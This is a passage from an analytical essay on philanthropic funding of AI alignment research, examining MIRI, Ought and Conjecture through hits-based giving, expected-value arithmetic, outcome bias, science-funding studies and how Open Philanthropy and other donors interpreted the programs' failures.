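The most valuable thing these programs used may have been the time of people who could have worked on something else. MIRI's 2017 program used 21 to 46 researcher-years, by the estimates above. Conjecture's accounts imply 46 employee-years in 2023 and 2024 alone, though some of those employees built products or ran the office. Ought had a small staff, but in October 2019 its participants together worked nearly as many hours a week as four full-time workers.

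Money is easier for donors to replace than a researcher with an unusual skill. MIRI took more than two years to add nine people to its research team.

How much other alignment research the field lost depends on what the people MIRI recruited would have done otherwise. For example, if the 2017 program used 30 researcher-years, and half of that time came from people who would have joined another alignment group, the field lost 15 researcher-years of other work. If the rest came from people who would have stayed in ordinary software jobs, their move to MIRI took labor from their old employers but not from alignment research. MIRI recruited both kinds of people, including a former OpenAI employee and someone from a software startup.

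Some of the time spent on these programs also built skills that people used elsewhere. While at MIRI, Hubinger mentored Adam Shimi, who later ran Refine. The researchers who left Conjecture after it dropped interpretability had learned the subject partly at the company's expense. Secrecy reduces this benefit, because people who leave can use what they learned but may not be free to explain it to others.

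People who disagree about alignment will also disagree about how much was lost. Someone who thinks prosaic alignment was making good progress will think MIRI's secret program took years of capable researchers' time from work that might have succeeded. If MIRI's leaders are right that alignment research everywhere has been far too slow, moving those researchers to another technical program would have gained little, and the main loss was the chance to start policy work several years earlier. That loss would be smaller if, as MIRI's leaders believe, few people outside the field were ready to listen before ChatGPT.

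## Hits-based giving and what a failed grant can show

Funders put somewhere between $19 million and $54 million into Ought, MIRI's undisclosed program and Conjecture, and none of the three achieved what its founders had hoped. This alone doesn't show that the money was badly spent. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, argued in *Hits-based giving* (2016) for funding work that will probably fail, and wrote that much of the best philanthropy may well fail.

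### The case for backing long shots

Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few large successes to justify the total spending. Karnofsky was open to grants with more than a 90% chance of failure if their expected value was high enough. A grant's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. In his example, one $1 million grant is certain to prevent 500 early deaths. Another $1 million grant has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise does nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so he considered them equally promising.

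Karnofsky's main evidence came from history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for farming research that helped start the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the birth control pill. Conservative donors spent heavily on changing the American legal profession without being able to predict whether they would succeed. Venture capitalists already take similar risks, and make most of their money from a few companies. Karnofsky also thought philanthropists are well placed to take such risks, because they don't need to make a profit or justify their work to voters.

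These examples show that long shots sometimes succeed, but not how often. Karnofsky acknowledged that he might be looking only at the successes, but argued that he had not picked these donors from thousands, since they would have been on a short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their subjects. This makes the examples somewhat more convincing, but a funder would still need to know how many similar projects failed and what they cost.

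### Working habits

Karnofsky rejected several rules that work well elsewhere, because they would have ruled out the biggest successes. He replaced each rule with a safeguard.

| Usual rule | Why he rejected it | What he kept |
|---|---|---|
| Require strong evidence | Gathering it takes money and time, so an idea that has it is rarely neglected | Study the subject deeply, or trust someone who has |
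| Follow expert opinion | The best opportunity may be to change that opinion | Treat it as a bad sign if no expert agrees |
| Avoid controversy | Changing social norms creates opponents | Never deceive or coerce people |
| Justify each grant fully in writing | Staff would avoid grants that are hard to explain | Publish the main pros and cons, the key premises and the process |
| Keep away from conflicts of interest | The best advisers may be friends of the staff or the applicants | Disclose the connections and look for counterarguments |

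He also wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, since a compromise among many people is likely to be sensible but unlikely to be extraordinary. Later evidence gives this some support. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes a study of the Novo Nordisk Foundation in which individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the reviewers met as a panel, novel proposals were 7% to 9% less likely to get funding than conventional ones with the same score.

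Karnofsky preferred to give strong leaders money with few conditions, and the general support grants to MIRI and Ought fit this preference. Such grants let researchers drop a bad idea quickly, but they may also leave the funder without an agreed goal for judging the results.

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the updated version of the essay, is stricter on this point. The organization now says it doesn't fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. Its staff forecast the odds of success and track how the forecasts turn out. It also puts more weight on an applicant's track record and has replaced the conservative legal movement with the polio vaccine in its list of historical successes.

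### When a long shot is worth the money

A grant is worth making if its expected benefit is greater than its cost and greater than the expected benefit of the best other use of the money:

$$pV > C \quad \text{and} \quad pV > A$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ the value of success, $C$ the cost and $A$ the expected benefit of the best alternative. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 10% chance of producing benefits worth $30 million. Its expected benefit is $3 million, three times its cost, but the funder should still turn it down if the same $1 million would produce an expected benefit of $4 million elsewhere.

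The answer depends heavily on $p$. If the true chance is 2%, the expected benefit is only $600,000 and the grant loses money on average. Small probabilities are hard to estimate, and few people can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 10% chance by reading a research plan.

A funder who compares a hundred proposals and funds those with the highest estimated value will also tend to pick the ones it has overestimated. Coefficient Giving suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour safer grants in some cases.

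### What a run of failures reveals

A funder who makes ten independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, has this chance of at least one success:

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

If each grant has an independent 10% chance of success, a funder who estimates every chance correctly will still see all ten grants fail about 35% of the time. With thirty grants, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 4%.

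Now suppose a critic thinks the funder is much worse at choosing grants than it believes, and that the true success rate is 2%. To see how far $n$ failures in a row support the critic, one divides their probability at a 2% success rate by their probability at a 10% rate:

$$\frac{0.98^n}{0.90^n}$$

The last column of the table assumes that an observer starts out thinking the two rates are equally likely.

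| Failures in a row | Probability if the rate is 10% | Probability if the rate is 2% | Ratio | Observer's new probability that the rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 30 | 4% | 55% | 13 | 93% |

An observer learns almost nothing from a single failure. Ten failures should make the observer lean towards the critic, and thirty are strong evidence for the critic's view. Ought's experiments, MIRI's two programs and Conjecture's plan give a ratio of only about 1.4 in the critic's favor, even if they all count as complete and independent failures.

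Successes are rarer than failures, so each one is stronger evidence about the success rate. One success is five times as likely at a 10% rate as at a 2% rate. If one of ten grants succeeds, that overall result is about 2.3 times as likely at the 10% rate, even though most of the grants failed.

### Bets that fail together

These calculations assume that grants fail independently of one another. That is often wrong in a small field, where many projects may depend on the same assumption about the future.

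Suppose ten projects can succeed only if advanced AI arrives slowly, and the chance of that is 20%. If it does arrive slowly, each project has a 50% chance of success. Each grant then has a 10% chance overall, and the funder can expect one success on average, just as with ten independent projects that each have a 10% chance. But the chance of at least one success is about 20%, compared with 65% if the projects were independent. The funder will usually get no successes and occasionally get about five.

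A run of failures is also weaker evidence about the funder's ability to choose grants. In the same example, the success rate would be 2% if the chance of slow progress were 4%. Ten failures would then have a probability of about 96%, compared with 80% at the 10% success rate, so they favor the lower rate by a factor of only 1.2. Thirty failures give the same ratio, because nearly all of them have the same cause. The failures do show that the shared assumption was almost certainly false, since about half of the projects should have worked if AI had arrived slowly.

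The programs at Ought, MIRI and Conjecture were correlated in roughly this way, because each needed ordinary machine learning to advance slowly enough for its method to compete or be ready in time. A funder who supported all three to diversify would have been less protected than the differences between their research plans suggested.

Large funders can usually take more risk than individual scientists because they can spread it over many projects. But Franzoni and Veugelers point out that this works only if the projects are uncorrelated enough, which is hard to judge across different fields and methods. They think it is easier when a funder pays for several competing solutions to one defined problem, as the American defence research agency DARPA does.

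### Judging the decision and judging the result

Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a decision when it turns out badly, even if the person who made it could not have known better. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with the results. The students knew they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still tended to rate the thinking as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good.

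A person with outcome bias may know the exact odds and still blame someone for losing a sensible bet. This differs from hindsight bias, which leads people to believe that a result was more predictable than it was. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first of the original experiments with 692 people instead of 20. They compared separate groups of participants and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

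Ignoring results would also be a mistake. Unlike the students, a grant reviewer doesn't know the true odds, and the result is some evidence about them. But a single failed long shot should change the reviewer's mind very little. Reviewers can often learn more by asking what the funder knew when it made the grant, whom it consulted, what else it could have funded and when it should have stopped.

Sempere (2022) made a criticism of this kind in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*. Open Philanthropy had given $200 million to the cause between 2013 and 2021. Sempere estimated that these grants did distinctly less good than its global health grants, and argued that the funder could have realized this earlier. Defenders answered that the grants were meant to build a movement whose benefits would come later. This dispute is about the quality of the decision,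 so neither a bad nor a good result would settle it. If the information was available years earlier, expecting most grants to fail doesn't excuse the funder's delay.

### What makes a failure informative

A failure is strong evidence against an idea only if a sound idea would probably have succeeded. Suppose a sound idea would fail a test 10% of the time and an unsound one 80% of the time. Someone who gave the idea a 50% chance of being sound should lower that to 11% after it fails. But if a sound idea would fail 80% of the time and an unsound one 95%, the chance should fall only to 46%. Many ambitious research programs resemble the second case, because the money may run out before even a correct theory can be developed.

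Researchers can make a failure more informative by stating in advance what they expect. Otherwise they can decide afterwards that a poor result was what they had wanted to learn, or choose the most flattering way to analyse it. Ought weakened its film-review experiment by choosing the scoring rules after seeing the data.

The test must also be one the idea could fail. MIRI reported a feeling of growing clarity, which is not such a test, and Conjecture never published a test that cognitive emulation could fail.

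Finally, other people need an account of what happened, such as Shimi's review of Refine. Some scientific journals now encourage such openness through registered reports, which they agree to publish even if the results are disappointing. Franzoni and Veugelers report that more than 300 journals, including *Nature*, had adopted the practice.

An informative failure has value of its own. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, note that failed experiments often make later research more productive, though the scientists or firms that paid for them may not get the benefit. If a clear failure is worth $I$ to everyone else, the expected benefit of a grant becomes

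$$pV + (1-p)I$$

A $1 million grant with a 10% chance of producing $8 million in benefits has an expected benefit of $800,000, so it is not worth making on that basis alone. If a failure would save other funders $500,000 that they would have spent on the same idea, the 90% chance of failure adds $450,000, and the total rises to $1.25 million. A program that keeps its results secret loses most of that added benefit. MIRI's donors therefore needed a higher chance of success, or a more valuable success, to justify the same spending.

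### Evidence from science funding

No experiment has compared hits-based giving with cautious giving in AI safety. The closest evidence comes from biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organization, with scientists funded mainly by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

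HHMI usually appointed its investigators for five years and expected to renew them at least once. It supported people instead of projects, so they could change direction without asking. Its first review was lenient, and investigators who weren't renewed got two more years of funding while they looked for another source. A standard NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a defined project and was hard to renew after a failure.

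An NIH-funded scientist could still make a breakthrough by ignoring the agency's advice. In 1980 Mario Capecchi proposed three projects, and reviewers urged him to drop the one on altering specific genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into that project. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he hadn't followed their advice, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Capecchi believed he would have lost his funding if the project had failed.

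To test whether more tolerant funding has a general effect, Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995 and 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. After removing people with no good match in the other group, they had 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to prize winners who had resembled the HHMI investigators before the appointments, then compared how much each group's output changed.

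HHMI support was associated with 39% more papers overall and about 96% more papers among the most-cited 1% in the field. HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work. This is consistent with their taking more risks, and is harder to explain if HHMI had only picked people who were going to do well anyway. The two groups performed about equally for the first three years and diverged only after four or five, so a funder who compared them at the end of a typical three-year grant would have seen no advantage.

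The study has important limits. HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, and its panels may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The investigators also had more money than scientists funded by the NIH and did not publish more papers per dollar. Azoulay and colleagues could not separate the effect of tolerating failure from the effects of longer funding, greater freedom and better advice.

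The HHMI investigators were already outstanding scientists in an established field. They presented their work at annual meetings and had to defend it before a panel of leading outside scientists to keep their appointments. MIRI had patient donors and a great deal of freedom, but its undisclosed program received little outside criticism of this kind. The HHMI results are therefore weak support for funding research that outsiders can't examine.

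Later studies suggest that longer grants alone may change little. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 American professors how they would use a hypothetical grant whose size and length were chosen at random. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to pursue risky projects. Realistic changes of 15% to 30% in size or length altered the chance of choosing a particular strategy by just one or two percentage points. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but the result makes sense. Researchers without tenure, including staff at small nonprofits, have reason to be cautious even with a long grant if they could lose their jobs after a failure.

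Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 periods of NIH funding from 1980 to 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including whether the resulting papers were unusually successful or unsuccessful and whether the scientist had moved away from earlier work. The riskiest tenth of grants had renewal rates 4 to 11 percentage points lower than the least risky tenth, depending on the measure. When the NIH renewed riskier grants, patents cited the resulting papers more often. This suggests the NIH may be too cautious, though the lower renewal rates could partly be a sensible response to projects that were going badly.

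A commitment to tolerate early failure can also lead a funder to choose less radical projects, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) showed for investors in a theoretical model in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*. Radical projects are more likely to produce bad news, which makes a promise to continue funding them more expensive. An investor who can stop early has less to lose by trying a strange idea.

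But small first payments favour ideas that people can test quickly. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that venture capitalists had begun giving a little money to many startups and abandoning more of them. This shifted innovation toward fields where early experiments are cheap and revealing, and away from complex technologies where they are not. The approach would have suited Ought's reading experiments but not MIRI's mathematics, because a year of work on a sound theory might look much like a year of work on a bad one.

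### Objections to hits-based giving

A funder that expects nine grants in ten to fail can explain away almost any disappointing record. Karnofsky thought people could distinguish a hits-based approach from arrogance by whether a funder admits its uncertainty and works hard to understand the case against its ideas. These are good habits, but a funder can have them and still judge grants poorly.

Recorded forecasts provide a better answer. If a funder gives each of 100 independent grants a 10% chance of success and all of them fail, its forecasts were almost certainly wrong, since accurate ones would lead to that result less than once in 30,000 times. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016) proposed checking the theory by counting the successes among large funders' biggest grants, and offered $1,500 to anyone who would do the count.

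Alignment funders also may not know whether research made advanced AI safe until such AI exists, but they can forecast intermediate results. In 2018, for example, a grantmaker could have written down the chance that Ought's judges would pick the honest expert in at least 80% of games by the end of 2019. Comparing that forecast with the result would have tested the grantmaker's understanding of the project, though good results would not have guaranteed safer AI.

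Another objection is that funders can present a failure as a success by claiming vague influence. Someone could credit Conjecture's investors with the later popularity of sparse autoencoders, or Ought's donors with every useful answer from Elicit. Even clear successes raise this problem. Coefficient Giving counts its support for the biochemist David Baker among its hits. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but he was already a leader in protein design when the first large grant arrived in 2017.

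Funders can reply that influence is real even when it is hard to measure, and that Baker's lab used the money to build tools that scientists now rely on. But the credit funders can claim depends on how much would have happened without the grant. If there was a 70% chance that someone else would have paid for the same work at the same time, they should claim only 30% of the work's value. They should also decide beforehand what kinds of influence will count, and look for harmful influence as carefully as they look for helpful influence.

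The simple formula treats failure as worth nothing, but some projects make the world worse. If a grant has a probability $q$ of causing harm $H$, its expected value before costs is

$$pV - qH$$

Suppose Karnofsky's risky grant, which has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, also has a 5% chance of causing 12,000. Its expected effect would then be 100 additional deaths. Karnofsky noted that he chose his historical examples for the size of their impact, not because the impact was good. He advised funders to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best, and Coefficient Giving says it looks for projects whose worst case is acceptable.

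In alignment research, the worst case for a grant includes helping companies build dangerous AI sooner. MIRI and Conjecture kept much of their work secret partly to prevent this. Secrecy may have reduced the risk, but it also made any harm harder for critics to notice. Funders then had to rely more on estimates of the danger from researchers who already believed in the project.

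## How funders interpreted the outcomes

Open Philanthropy did not want to rely on MIRI's own view of its research, so it had twelve experts review the work before making its first grant to MIRI in 2016. Most of them were unimpressed, but Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway and published its reasons at length. Its pages on later grants are much shorter, and it made its 2020 grant ten months before MIRI reported that the 2017 program had failed. These documents therefore cover the funder's reasons for making the grants much better than its view of the results.

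### The expert reviews of 2016

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for recent results it was proud of and received five, all from agent foundations. At the funder's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, to show what an extra researcher might contribute. Technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei divided the four written papers among themselves. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. The fifth result, logical induction, was not yet written up, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, judged it from a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make AI safer.

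Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, with much less confidence, that its agenda had little potential to reduce the danger from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Open Philanthropy's advisers compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems use deep learning, so that scenario looks much more likely.

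One paper did impress the reviewers. In it, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar extended HOL, a system for checking proofs, so that it could reason about its own proofs to a chosen depth. This was a working version of the layered approach to the Löbian obstacle, in which each extra layer requires assuming that an even larger kind of infinite set exists. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on a program that updates itself.

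Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that the paper mattered for safety, however good it was. One expected developers to train AI systems to reason well and then find out by experience how reliable they were. Another called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than most safety research because AI would probably reason by rules of thumb instead of proofs.

### MIRI's reply

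In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted much of this. He agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. But he argued that a rule of thumb approximates some ideal method, and if the ideal method fails when it reasons about itself, the approximation probably will too.

Soares also agreed that two of the papers were not especially compelling by themselves. One gave a way to keep probabilities consistent with logic, so that the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true never add up to more than 1. The other gave a way to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit turns up in pi. The simple methods for these two tasks did not work together, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction. A reviewer who read either paper alone could easily have missed its value.

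Another reviewer, who admitted not having read the papers carefully, wrote that MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares answered that MIRI deliberately chose questions that fit poorly into established fields, hoping some deep problems would turn out to be easy but neglected.

Before the reviews, MIRI had predicted that the experts would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. If that was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence about the quality of the research, but MIRI then needed another way for outsiders to judge its work. Soares hoped that judging it would become easier as MIRI built up a record of solving problems or failing to solve them.

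He thought two disagreements explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisers'. MIRI was more pessimistic about aligning an AI whose reasoning nobody understood in a principled way, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. The first disagreement is unresolved, but events have favoured the advisers on the second. MIRI's search for a new foundation failed, and companies kept using deep learning.

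### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI three times as much per year, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this because it had doubts about the research, but thought one could argue for almost any grant between nothing and that amount.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly because its own assessment of the research might be wrong. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it. Open Philanthropy also expected MIRI to draw more technical people into the field, valued its unusual pessimism about standard approaches, and wanted to recognize its early work in describing the alignment problem. It counted part of the grant as thanks for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. Most of these reasons did not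 depend on the mathematics proving useful.

The funder thought that in two years it would probably want a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research, impressive results from a new machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit. Without a stronger case for the research, it thought it was unlikely to still be renewing its support in two or three years.

In 2017, before the first renewal, Dewey put numbers on his own doubts. If MIRI's theory of reliable reasoning reached maturity and people did little other alignment research, he gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping developers build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% to allow for other research, especially Christiano's proposal to train AI on human reasoning. Both figures assume that the theory reaches maturity, so the chance that the research ever helps is

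$$P(\text{helps}) = P(\text{matures}) \times P(\text{helps} \mid \text{matures})$$

If the theory had, for example, a 30% chance of reaching maturity, the 10% estimate would imply only a 3% chance of success.

Dewey objected mainly that he knew of no case where anyone had used a complete mathematical theory of reasoning, such as AIXI, to predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. He also thought a very promising theory would have won over more AI researchers. But he was reluctant to dismiss MIRI's judgment, and he had seen its work on decision theory win over few philosophers even though he thought it was a significant advance. He wanted MIRI to have enough money for others to find out if he was wrong, and thought it was already about the right size for that.

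### The review that raised MIRI's grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI at two and a half times the previous yearly amount, sooner than it had planned. The main reason was a machine-learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy described the unnamed reviewer as interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field. It had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's work.

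Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it had become more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it was less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement.

For a funder of long shots, one enthusiastic expert can matter more than several unimpressed ones. How much that enthusiasm matters depends partly on how many experts the funder asked. If each of ten experts had a 5% chance of loving a weak result, at least one would love it about 40% of the time. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked about logical induction, but the reviewer's reputation makes it somewhat less likely that the praise came by chance.

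The review also concerned published mathematics, while MIRI's largest program over the next three years was its undisclosed search for new foundations for AI. Open Philanthropy had given general support, so MIRI could spend the money on either. But a good opinion of logical induction was much weaker evidence about the undisclosed program than about the published work.

### A committee sets the amounts

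By early 2019 a committee was deciding how much Open Philanthropy gave to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) describes how staff and trusted outside advisers read material from several organizations, discussed it and voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Members could also vote to save some of the money. Each grant was the average of the votes:

$$g = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_k}{k}$$

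Open Philanthropy preferred averaging committee members' votes to deciding by majority because averages left room for individual judgment, in keeping with its hits-based approach. If five members voted to give an organization nothing, nothing, $1 million, $4 million and $10 million, the average would be $3 million, though most of them wanted to give $1 million or less. The final figure may not match any member's reasoning, which makes it hard to explain or to learn from later.

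Open Philanthropy gave almost no reasons on its pages for the 2019 and 2020 grants to MIRI. It wrote on both that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before and that the committee had set the amount. Neither page mentions the nondisclosure policy that MIRI had announced in November 2018. Open Philanthropy had asked in 2016 for a case that was easier to evaluate, but MIRI then made its research harder to evaluate and its funding still grew. The committee may have seen private material that justified the increase, but outsiders can't tell.

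Open Philanthropy wrote that it was not providing the accountability and vetting it would ideally like, and that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations went deeper than they did. This warning mattered for anyone who gave to MIRI because a large funder had already checked it.

The 2020 grant to MIRI covered two years. Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022, around the time the grant ran out, and specialist teams took over its work. The grant page gives no criteria for renewal, so the grant's expiry is not evidence that Open Philanthropy had judged the research a failure. MIRI had already reached its own conclusion about the research by then, and a funder could also have decided against giving more because MIRI had large reserves.

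### What would have counted as success for Ought

Open Philanthropy's first grant to Ought was almost the same size as its first to MIRI, but it published a much thinner case for the Ought grant. It thought the research was important and neglected, and that Andreas Stuhlmüller would notice problems and change his plans. It mentioned minor signs of promise, such as a place in a Stanford start-up program. It also wrote that Christiano was excited by Ought's work, adding "we trust his judgement".

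Ought was testing an idea of Christiano's, so he understood the work better than almost anyone but was a poor choice as the only expert named in support of it. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was one of its advisers and was giving Ought money himself. Unlike with MIRI's papers, it published no outside reviews, but Ought was new and had little work to review.

Open Philanthropy planned to judge the grant by holding a yearly phone call and reviewing whatever Ought had published. Staff would ask about hiring, research, software and testing, and whether other researchers were building on the work. Dewey expected to lean strongly towards renewal if the research impressed staff and advisers. Open Philanthropy considered academic papers a bonus. It did not set a measurable target, although Coefficient Giving now wants to know beforehand what success would look like.

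Open Philanthropy gave Ought a second grant in November 2019, a month after Ought reported that it had not yet shown that its method worked reliably. Careful early work may still have impressed the advisers, but Open Philanthropy published no assessment of the experiments. Its page on the third grant, from January 2020, describes Ought as researching factored cognition, although the factored evaluation experiments had ended the month before.

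Ought continued to receive funding after it changed course. For example, Longterm Wiki lists a general support grant to Elicit in January 2023. A loss of donors was therefore not the reason Ought stopped its human experiments. But people who paid for a research assistant in 2023 did not necessarily endorse the experiments of 2019.

### Other donors

A donor who published yearly comparisons of AI safety charities under the pseudonym Larks called MIRI "a long-shot bet" in an early review. The bet was that MIRI's unusual view of the problem was correct, in which case nobody else could easily replace MIRI.

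The donor had given to MIRI for many years but stopped in December 2018, mainly because of its new secrecy. Refusing to fund secret work might push researchers to publish dangerous ideas to get funding. On the other hand, a group might use secrecy to hide a lack of results, or keep its work secret because it enjoyed believing that its results were exciting. The donor considered whether large funders could read the private research and vouch for it to everyone else. Open Philanthropy's admission about its own vetting suggests that small donors could not assume this was happening. The donor thought Ought was a very valuable project that year, but that some other groups needed money slightly more urgently.

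Other funders' support is harder to interpret. In spring 2020, MIRI announced a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and said the fund would publish its reasons within weeks. Those reasons could not reflect the failure that MIRI reported that December. The Survival and Flourishing Fund matched donations to MIRI in late 2025, but by then MIRI worked mainly on policy and communications.

Conjecture's venture investors had no obligation to explain publicly how they judged its results. Plural explained why Ian Hogarth got involved, but a reason for investing is not a judgment of what the company achieved. The investors' returns would not measure the value of its safety research either, since a company can lose money on sound research or make money from a product that has little to do with safety.

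### Four readings of the record

Some people think the programs were good bets that lost. Duncan Sabien, for example, called one MIRI research push the right bet even though it had produced essentially nothing. Open Philanthropy reasoned similarly in 2017. It expected the research to fail but thought the small chance of great value was worth funding. But Dewey's figures are also consistent with a chance of success too low to justify the cost.

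Others see the programs, especially MIRI's, as evidence that theory fails without feedback from real systems. Open Philanthropy's staff already suspected this in 2016. They thought safety research was likely to work best when closely tied to leading machine-learning research, and worried that only one MIRI researcher, a recent hire, had much hands-on experience of it. MIRI's defenders can give the same answer they give other critics of the theory, that developers may not get a second chance. This interpretation also fits Conjecture poorly, because its disappointing early research was largely on real language models.

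A more hopeful view is that the work stopped before it had a fair test. Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy have acted on something like this view by continuing their research elsewhere. It is easiest to defend for Ought, which never ran the deeper trees its hypothesis was about, and for Conjecture, which never published a test of boundedness. It is harder to defend for agent foundations, which MIRI supported for about 11 years. Defenders have to argue that such deep theories take even longer to develop. That may be true, but the same argument could be used to explain almost any lack of results.

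Finally, some people find the main value of these programs in the researchers they trained and the ideas others borrowed, most clearly sparse autoencoders. Open Philanthropy gave this kind of benefit as a reason for its first MIRI grant, before the research failed, noting that MIRI had already inspired or helped other useful researchers. But it did not say how many new researchers would justify the money, and some of them would have entered the field anyway.

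These readings can all be partly true, and each may fit some programs better than others. Where two conflict, a particular fact would help decide between them.

| Readings in conflict | Fact on which they part |
|---|---|
| Good bets that lost, or theory without feedback | How often similar theories had succeeded without working systems to test them on, as far as funders could have known |
| Good bets that lost, or stopped too early | Whether a sound idea would probably have shown results by the time the work stopped |
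| Good bets that lost, or value in people and ideas | Whether the benefits to other research were worth more than the programs cost |
| Theory without feedback, or stopped too early | Whether more years of the same theoretical work lead to methods that help with real AI systems |
| Theory without feedback, or value in people and ideas | Whether the ideas others found useful came from pure theory or from work with real models |
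| Stopped too early, or value in people and ideas | Whether researchers can finish the work elsewhere or needed the original team |

Some of the evidence is private. MIRI knows what its undisclosed program tried and where it got stuck. Open Philanthropy's committee members know what they read before they voted, and could say whether they expected the research to work or were mainly paying for MIRI's wider influence. Kosoy and Demski may eventually provide better evidence about the theory if their results help someone build or check a real system.
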